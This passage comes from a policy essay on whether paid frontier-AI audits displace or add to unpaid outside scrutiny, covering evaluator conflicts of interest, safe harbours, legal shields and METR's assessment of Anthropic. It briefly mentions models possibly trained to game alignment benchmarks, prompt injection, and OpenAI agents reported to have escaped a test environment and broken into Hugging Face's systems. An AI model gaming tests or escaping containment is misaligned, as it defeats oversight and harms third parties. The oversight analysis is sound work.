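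More than 100 people, many of them academics or heads of evaluation groups, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no pay that depends on their findings.
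- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
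- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees.

Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business, since it is Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes further than a time-limited redaction. Several signatories run or work for evaluators and would gain from better access, but they called embedded evaluation a complement to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it.

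#### Could outsiders lose access they never had?

Paid audits that use internal evidence largely don't displace academic work, because academics never had access to Anthropic's internal data or OpenAI's unreleased models. For example, METR's study of research at Anthropic displaced no academic paper of the same kind, since no academic could have written one.

Outsiders do have the public product, but a developer can make it less useful to study without closing their accounts. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a policy that would have covertly limited how far the model Claude Fable 5 helped people to develop competing AI models. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. If the limits had stayed hidden, an outsider who tested the model's skill at AI research might have measured a weakened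 version without knowing it. The report doesn't link the policy to audits, so the case isn't evidence of crowding out.

Evaluators could also lose the freedom to examine several developers. Suppose four evaluators each study five developers and find two problems at each, 40 in all. If each evaluator had to choose one developer, it would need to find 10 problems there to keep the total at 40. Inside access might make that possible, but a developer that nobody chose would get no scrutiny from them. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so evidently neither company imposed such a rule on METR as an organisation. A rule for individual staff would do less damage, though it would still limit an evaluator with few specialists.

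Groups that work from public evidence have the least to lose if developers cut official ties with them. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that losing those ties would be a bummer for Redwood but not an existential threat.

If an evaluator only moves staff from outside work to inside work, the result is close to displacement. Net reduction becomes plausible if the developer also slows everyone else's work, or if scrutiny is measured by public findings and confidentiality hides most of what the evaluator finds. To look for such a change, researchers could compare dated copies of developers' terms of service, records of research accounts and suspensions, and the amount each evaluator publishes about other developers before and after it starts working inside one. A decline in unpaid scrutiny of developers that had hired auditors, but not of similar developers that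 had not, would suggest crowding out.

#### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour protects people who test a model in good faith from account bans and legal action. Software companies already offer this protection to people who look for security flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review that found none of seven leading AI developers offered comprehensive protection. The developers' terms prohibited much safety testing, including attempts to break a model's safeguards to see whether it could threaten national security. Many companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for safe harbours.

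Those barriers predate the paid audits of 2026, so the audits did not cause them. Even without paid audits, there would be less unpaid scrutiny than there could be, because outsiders who fear a ban hold back. A safe harbour would therefore increase unpaid scrutiny directly and make it harder for a developer to respond to outside criticism by closing the critic's account, though it would not give outsiders any internal documents.

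Some developers have built partial substitutes. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI created a separate public channel for reporting safety flaws, including prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file. Reporting channels can carry restrictions. As of July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty terms required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Bounties also blur the line between paid and unpaid work. If a hobbyist who would have reported a flaw for nothing is paid for the same report, the crowd-out rate is one, even though the same person has found the same flaw.

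### Staff and grants

Few people can test a frontier model well, and an audit industry will want to hire them. A university laboratory that loses a researcher to an audit firm does less unpaid work unless it can find a replacement. Suppose a share h of the auditors' new staff come from unpaid groups, and those groups refill a share r of the vacancies with people who were not already doing unpaid scrutiny. If everyone works the same hours, the crowd-out rate in hours is

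c = h(1 − r)

If 60% of auditors come from unpaid groups and the groups refill half the vacancies, c is 0.3. Under these assumptions c can't exceed one, so hiring alone leads at worst to displacement in hours. The rate could be lower in findings, because an auditor with internal access may find more in a day than the same person could at a university. However, c can exceed one if a small team stops work when one person leaves. If a laboratory's only engineer goes to an audit firm and four colleagues can no longer run their tests, the firm gains one person and unpaid scrutiny loses five.

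METR's study of Anthropic's research gives a rough idea of how many people audits might need. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks for one subject at one company. If each of the six companies in the White House accord bought four studies of that size a year, auditors would need around 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 full-time people. Accenture could easily spare that many, but losing most of the 14 might noticeably reduce the capacity of the nonprofits and universities, especially since a full audit of an organisation would take more work than METR's study did.

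How much hiring for paid audits reduces unpaid scrutiny depends heavily on whether the money trains new people. Anthropic and Accenture say their planned investment will build capacity, which could enlarge the field over five years. But the supply of experienced evaluators can't grow much in the next year or two, so higher salaries would mainly move existing evaluators between jobs. The crowd-out rate from hiring may therefore start high and fall later.

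Paid audits could also reduce grant funding. A foundation that pays for evaluation because nobody else does may reasonably decide, once developers are paying, that its money would do more good elsewhere. If it overestimates what the audits cover, it will cut too much. Several nonprofits could then shrink at once, and because they have fixed costs, even a modest cut in funding could force them to lose whole teams.

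Apollo's conversion from a nonprofit into a company is the closest AI case. Apollo moved towards commercial funding, but philanthropy still supports part of its work, so the case does not show developers' fees displacing grants.

An analyst could test the hiring effect by collecting the job histories of paid auditors' staff and checking how long their old posts stayed vacant. To test the effect on grants, the analyst could compare grants for evaluating developers with grants for other AI safety work before and after September 2026. Many grants run for more than a year, so a cut might not appear until 2027 or later. Until someone does this, the argument that paid audits draw staff and money away from unpaid scrutiny rests on the small size of the field, without a count of the people or dollars that have moved.

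#### A clearinghouse for fees

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system but would no longer choose their own auditors. They compare this with the audits of public companies, whose auditors need accreditation from an independent board under government oversight. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which makes it harder for government to do the testing itself.

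The plan addresses the auditor's fear of losing a client, and it resembles the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer. It does less for unpaid scrutiny. Accredited auditors would still recruit from universities and nonprofits, and the plan is also meant to attract new firms to the market, which would increase demand for the same people. Because the plan is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. If the clearinghouse spent a fixed part of its fees on independent research, on topics no developer could choose, it could offset some of the loss it caused. That requirement would matter more to unpaid groups than how auditors are assigned.

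### Reassurance

Someone who learns that an auditor has examined a company may stop asking questions about it. An editor might give the next complaint less space, a legislator might wait for the auditor's report before calling a hearing, and an academic's critical paper might attract less notice. This can cause a net reduction in scrutiny if people think the auditor found more than they did, which is an easy mistake when the evidence is secret.

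Buck calls an assessment "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, when an evaluator publishes conclusions drawn from private facts but not the facts themselves. Readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and they may not know how much judgement the assessment required. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. An auditor who confirmed the scores would show only that the company ran the tests honestly, but a newspaper reader could easily take this to mean that the model is safe.

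Companies have used narrow results in this way before. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, described its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained its pictures of faces. They also cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its product and controlled the publication process. Conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Both cases show how a company can use a result to suggest more than it established, but neither shows that journalists or researchers scrutinized the company less as a consequence.

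In the autumn of 2026, outside assessments of AI developers seem to have drawn more attention to the developers. NPR reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic had raised concern about AI systems building more powerful successors, and that some people had called for new regulation. Two days after OpenAI announced its four assessors, NPR's story focused on how far the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. This is weak evidence that outside assessments don't reassure people, because the arrangements were new, the assessors were mostly unpaid, and many people were already worried about AI. A clean report from a paid auditor in its fourth year might get one paragraph in the business pages and stop a reporter from looking further.

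Evaluators can reduce false reassurance by reporting what they could not examine. EconoTimes reported that Apollo Research considers its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI, and that it has already used that right to complain that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Repeatable tests would also help, because other researchers could check part of the result themselves. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, says such tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

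To measure the effect, a researcher could count critical news stories about each developer before and after its first paid audit, using developers without audits as a comparison. In a survey, the researcher could also show people the same complaint about a company with and without the word "audited". This would measure whether people feel reassured, but only the story count could show whether scrutiny falls.

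### Protection in court

A law can reward a company for buying an audit by protecting it from lawsuits. The strongest protection is immunity, which blocks the claim altogether. An affirmative defence defeats the claim if the company proves that it met the law's conditions, such as holding a valid certificate. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, since the court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

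The term "safe harbour" is confusing because people use it for two protections that have opposite effects on unpaid scrutiny. The kind discussed here protects developers and makes it less rewarding to find a flaw, while the other protects researchers and makes it less risky to look for one.

Lawsuits add to scrutiny by paying for investigations. Raji and colleagues include specialist law firms among the outsiders who oversee algorithms, and list several successful lawsuits among the results of outside work. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, some of which reporters and academics may later read. Suppose a law firm would earn $2 million from winning a case that costs $300,000 to investigate. With a 20% chance of success, the expected fee is $400,000 and the firm goes ahead. If a certificate halves that chance to 10%, the expected fee falls to $200,000 and the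 firm drops the case, so none of the investigation happens.

A legal shield could cause a net reduction in scrutiny even if the audit were competent, because the auditor might test a model for dangerous abilities and never look at the injury that a law firm would have investigated. The shield would reduce scrutiny most if it covered every claim against a certified developer, regardless of what the auditor had examined.

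Supporters of such shields can reasonably reply that companies may refuse to buy audits if they expect the findings to help their opponents in court, so a shield could produce audits that would not otherwise exist. Courts can also already treat a careful audit as a sign of reasonable care, so a weak presumption might change few cases. An audit may also prevent harm, whereas most injury claims come after somebody has been hurt.

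Legislators could keep most of that benefit by protecting a developer only against claims about the risks its auditor tested. They could also withdraw the protection from a developer that hid information from the auditor, and preserve claimants' right to demand documents. If only some states passed such shields, researchers could compare the number of lawsuits in each state and the documents those lawsuits produced. The comparison would be imperfect because developers sell nationally and claimants can sometimes choose where to sue.

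### What counts as a risk

An auditor works from a list of criteria, and that list can come to determine which risks other people study. A regulator asks for evidence on the listed risks, so the developer pays for tests of them, and funders and journals start to treat those risks as the serious ones. Researchers who study other harms find it harder to get money or attention. Some switch to the listed risks, which keeps the amount of unpaid scrutiny steady but makes it more like the audits.

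Raji and colleagues found an early form of this in policy on algorithms. They argue that European data protection law, the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act and several state and city proposals gave little attention to outsiders. The proposals tended to favour audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted". The paper counts work by anyone with an employment or contractual relationship with the company as internal oversight, including work by outside consultants the company hires. Detailed rules on what such an audit should contain then favoured the concerns that insiders could most easily measure.

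The paper gives several examples of what company-led work can leave out. Companies that make policing software attend to the police who buy it, although the people the police watch may want something different from it. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of promoting a narrow focus on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. These examples show that companies can choose a convenient agenda when they lead the work. They do not establish that outsiders then abandoned the neglected topics, and in some cases outsiders made the complaints.

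Official tests can miss important problems, as happened with facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested vendors' systems, but for years it did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an audit by outside researchers, measured these differences and helped make the problem prominent. NIST reported in 2019 that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST is a government body, so this is only an analogy to paid auditing. But a researcher who had accepted NIST's tests as a complete list of what mattered would have had no reason to look for demographic differences.

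The new assessments of AI developers also focus on particular subjects. OpenAI's initial four concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. These subjects are serious and hard for outsiders to study, so they are a sensible choice for people with inside access. But the assessments leave out much of what worries the public, such as chatbots' effects on children. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight and that it will continue its public research and investigations of incidents. It works on both child safety and rogue AI agents, so a change in how it divides its time between the two would be an early sign of this effect.

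A simple count of findings would miss a shift in outsiders' attention toward the problems auditors check. Suppose 100 problems exist, 50 on the auditors' list and 50 off it. Without audits, outsiders find 20 of each. Once audits begin, auditors find 20 listed problems, while outsiders shift their effort and find 30 listed problems and 10 unlisted ones. Outsiders still report 40 problems, so the crowd-out rate is zero. If auditors and outsiders find listed problems independently, the share of all problems found rises from 40% to about 48%, but the number of unlisted problems found falls from 20 to 10. Anyone measuring crowding out should therefore sort outside papers and news investigations by topic and check whether there is less outside work on unlisted harms at developers that buy audits.

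If audits move scarce experts from minor faults to catastrophic ones, the public may be better off even though minor faults get less scrutiny. But developers often choose the evaluator and help set the scope, and they are not neutral about which faults are minor. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that developers embed several organisations across different risk areas would widen the range of faults examined. Another option is to let complaints from users, academics or reporters trigger audits of AI developers, so that unpaid scrutiny helps decide what paid auditors examine. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other industries often begin with a complaint or a sign of elevated risk.

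## How could paid audits add to unpaid scrutiny?

Auditors can help outsiders because they see things that outsiders can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* bases its case for audits on this difference. Developers rarely publish the precise conditions under which they ran a test, and readers can't tell whether a developer has softened or withheld a bad result. An academic who repeats the test on the public product still won't know, but an auditor who can read internal records and interview staff has a much better chance of finding out.

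The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. For both, the auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". Four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
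- Level 2 requires more internal information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Publishing the level could reduce false reassurance, because a reporter who sees "level 1" has reason to keep asking questions. The paper's 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work from its proposals. But developers make a similar case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, writes that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's own expertise.

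Those are arguments that audits improve on what developers do alone. Audits increase unpaid scrutiny only if they give unpaid outsiders something useful, such as facts, leads or tools. Most of the cases so far involve evaluators that charge developers no fee, so they are only an analogy for paid audits.

### Facts outsiders could not get

METR's public November assessment of Anthropic drew on a lot of internal information, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny sets out the estimates, which vary a good deal with the method.

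| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI publishes, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of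 the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders could have worked out only some of this themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores for unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times.

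METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two versions are consistent, but nobody could have discovered the difference by testing Claude from outside.

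Other people used the assessment quickly. AP (2026) ran a story the same day. It reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz compared the result with earlier forecasts, including one by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

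In Britain, a committee of MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

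It is hard to tell how much of this activity was additional. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the same MPs published on 18 November, already listed independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. Mowshowitz writes about AI constantly and would probably have covered something else that week. METR's assessment may have added little to the number of articles and letters, but it gave people who were already interested a better question to ask, and it clearly added to the public findings about Anthropic.

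That gain depended on METR's right to publish its evidence as well as its verdict. Outsiders can argue about the 1.9 figure because METR published the alternatives, but they can't do the same with its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. To be as useful to outsiders, a paid auditor would need publication rights at least as strong as METR's.

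### Auditors as a target

Embedded evaluation also made the evaluators a new subject for critics to examine. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, written for NPR, Huo (2026) covered doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

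The most detailed criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026). It maps the ties between the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman also asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money funded the evaluators.

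People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluation, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026) answered with a second, more specific essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complaining that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and listing several loopholes. The table gives two of them.

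| AEF-1's condition | Bak-Coleman's objection | Bak-Coleman's example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report whether staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | METR answered "No" in its Anthropic assessment, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| The developer does not control the evaluator | A competitor could control the evaluator instead | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |

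Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties between family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

The objection about employment seems strongest to me, because developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his earlier job. Journals already have a simple remedy. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction. The Goodfire example is weaker, since the public announcements don't show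 that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

These examples do not show that a conflict changed a finding. Bak-Coleman says the first essay is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second essay, published on 3 December.

Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR disclosed them in the assessment. Other examples came from staff members' personal websites and an OpenAI system card. A consulting firm that published neither a staff list nor its conflicts of interest would have given Bak-Coleman much less evidence. Disclosing more can therefore expose an evaluator to more criticism, which may tempt it to disclose less unless every auditor has to meet the same disclosure standard.

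Nobody would have written these essays if developers had not been bringing in evaluators, so the assessments prompted this unpaid scrutiny. But the essays examine developers only indirectly, through their evaluators. If a critic spends ten days on METR instead of Anthropic, Anthropic receives ten fewer days of unpaid scrutiny. The essays could still help by correcting readers who expect too much from an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of audits, and Bak-Coleman has done some of that work without their funding.

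A confidential audit gives outsiders no new facts and little to criticize. Reporters may learn that an audit took place and who did it, but they can't check its findings or compare them with the developer's public claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report.

### Leads from outsiders

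Even a confidential auditor can follow up a problem that somebody else has noticed. For example, an academic might find odd behaviour in a public model, and an auditor could then check internal records for its cause. That would make the academic's report more valuable. If follow-up by auditors raised the chance of a repair from 10% to 30%, a researcher who cares about repairs would have three times as much reason to submit a report.

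The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to assess significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the systems themselves, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reviews after serious incidents. Users and journalists often notice harm first, so either proposal would give them some influence over what auditors examine.

It is harder to find an assessment of a frontier developer whose scope demonstrably came from an academic paper, a press story or a user's complaint. The dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research comes close. In a survey Anthropic had published, the staff who used AI most reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. Participants in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suspected that staff were overstating the effect. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided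 little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

The review shows how inside access could complement outside doubts. Forum participants could say that the numbers looked too high, but Anthropic's case also relied on internal tests, the full survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this non-public evidence through other work with the company.

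But the order of events doesn't establish that the forum influenced METR. The traceable influence ran the other way, because the thread cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In the May review, METR mentioned its own previous research on such surveys, so it could easily have reached the same criticism alone.

A similar sequence preceded the November assessment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguished several things Anthropic might mean by a fourfold gain. On the most straightforward reading, AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times faster. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely. METR then studied a related quantity, the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving. That pace also depends on computing power, so a doubling isn't a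 measure of how much more productive the staff have become. Again, there is no sign that Redwood's post determined what METR studied.

Outside reports can shape an audit only if the auditor is free to change its plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. OpenAI's four assessors have less freedom to do this, because each has a set task and OpenAI decides whether Transluce may have more access. An auditor paid a fixed fee also has a financial reason not to take on extra work. A contract could address both problems by reserving some of the auditor's time for outside reports. If the auditor then published a list of the reports it received and what it did about them, outsiders would know whether sending one was worthwhile, and researchers would have the evidence they now lack on how often outside reports shape audits.

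### Shared tools and methods

Evaluators also publish test methods, data and software that let other people do more in the same time. METR, for example, publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, used the new figures to argue that growth had reached about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The author also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. The analysis cost the author very little because METR had already run the tests, which are expensive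 to run on many models.

Unpaid work can also make high-access assessments easier. Epoch AI built its index largely with grants and donations, and METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's adaptation of that index. Because Epoch had published its method, outsiders could understand what METR was measuring.

Governments are trying to spread common methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has produced best-practice guidance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the guidance supports third-party evaluators, and expects shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare. It has also released an Engineering Playbook for evaluation. An academic who followed the same methods could compare their result on the public product with an auditor's result on the internal version, and a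 large difference would be worth investigating.

It is less clear how much academics use evaluators' tools. Transluce offers Docent, software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Docent's public documentation and community chat group suggest that it has users outside Transluce, but they don't show how many are academics or whether they study AI developers. Citations to METR or Transluce would be a poor measure of use, because a paper can cite a tool without using it. A researcher could instead search the methods sections and code of published papers for each tool, then check which of those papers report a problem with a particular developer's model.

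A cheaper method raises the number of outside findings only if outsiders do not cut their hours too much in response. If a tool reduces the time needed for each finding by a share k, and outsiders reduce their total time by a share t, then

new findings / old findings = (1 − t) / (1 − k)

Findings rise when k is greater than t. In the earlier example of crowding in, k was 20% and t was only 8%, so outsiders reported more problems. If they had cut their time by 30% instead, their findings would have fallen from 40 to 35.

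Shared tools could also make outsiders look for the same problems as auditors. Twenty academics who rerun an auditor's published test may catch an error in it, but they would add more coverage by trying different approaches. A tool such as Docent probably poses less of this risk than a fixed set of test questions, because its users can bring their own data and decide what to look for.

Fees may make auditors less likely to release their tools. A nonprofit that depends on grants gains from releasing its work because it can show donors that other people use it. A company that competes for audit contracts may prefer to keep a good test private, to stay ahead of rivals and to prevent developers from training their models to pass it. A developer that wanted its paid audits to help outsiders could require the auditor to release its general tools and keep only the test questions secret.

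## Has unpaid research on frontier developers fallen as paid audits have grown?

The available counts do not show a fall in unpaid research on frontier developers, but they can't rule one out or support an estimate of the crowd-out rate. The most systematic data on unpaid work stop in October 2025, and developers have openly paid for outside audits on a noticeable scale only since September 2026. Outsiders published many tests in 2026, particularly of what chatbots told voters, but these are weak evidence about crowding out because the new auditors mostly work on other subjects.

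### Counting the paid side

Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations in the 75 system cards described earlier. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card. At most, all of those were paid audits, but probably far fewer were, since regular outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute charge developers no fee.

Developers also use "external" for several different things. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of outside evaluation. OpenAI recruits experts to attack its models, works with specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and supports independent research, including Stanford's HELM tests. Experts whom OpenAI pays to attack a model are doing a paid audit and a government institute is not, so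 a count that relied on the word "external" would mix the two.

Assessments also vary widely in size. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 person-days, on the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or some 135 person-days, but each of the two would add one to a count of assessments.

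Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is still the only clear case of a frontier developer paying an embedded evaluator. Paid auditing has therefore grown very little so far, and a small ΔP makes the crowd-out rate almost impossible to estimate. Suppose outsiders report about 200 problems a year, and that this number varies by 20 either way for reasons unrelated to audits. If new audits find only two problems, an analyst could get a crowd-out rate anywhere from −10 to 10 even though the audits had no effect on outside reports. If they find 100, the range narrows to −0.2 to 0.2.

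### Counting the unpaid side

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic count of outside work. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published alongside new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which outsiders alone produced. They scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

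Outside evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports, and scored higher on all seven subjects. The comparison favors outside evaluations, though, because the researchers searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones from those searches, whereas a developer scored zero on any subject its report left out. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was described, not how good it was.

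The clearest trend in the study is a decline in developers' own reporting. Their average score across the seven subjects fell from 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for those released in the second quarter of 2025, then partly recovered to 0.66 in the next quarter. The mix of companies changed over that time, but the researchers also found declines within companies. Meta evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. An employee of one developer told the researchers in an interview that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

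None of this could be a response to the paid audits of 2026. But it suggests that developers' own reports would be a poor replacement for outside research on bias and similar subjects if outsiders stopped. Outsiders can't do much on some subjects either, such as the conditions of data and moderation workers. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned these conditions, and there was hardly any outside work on them, because outsiders need the developer to disclose who the workers are and where they are.

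Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their study therefore misses most of the work that paid audits seem most likely to displace. Their published dataset records the year of each evaluation, so it could provide a yearly baseline for the period before the audits began. Extending that baseline past September 2026 would mean waiting for new research to be published. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025 and their paper appeared in a conference's 2026 proceedings, so academic projects dropped in the autumn of 2026 may not reduce the number of published papers until well into 2027.

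Independent flaw reports are harder to count than papers. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that software testers who find a flaw have established rules about whom to tell and when, but that researchers who find one in an AI model largely improvise. Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, said AI lacks a unified list of products and weaknesses. Without one, two people can report the same flaw under different names to different companies, so an annual total would mean little.

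### A test of what chatbots tell voters

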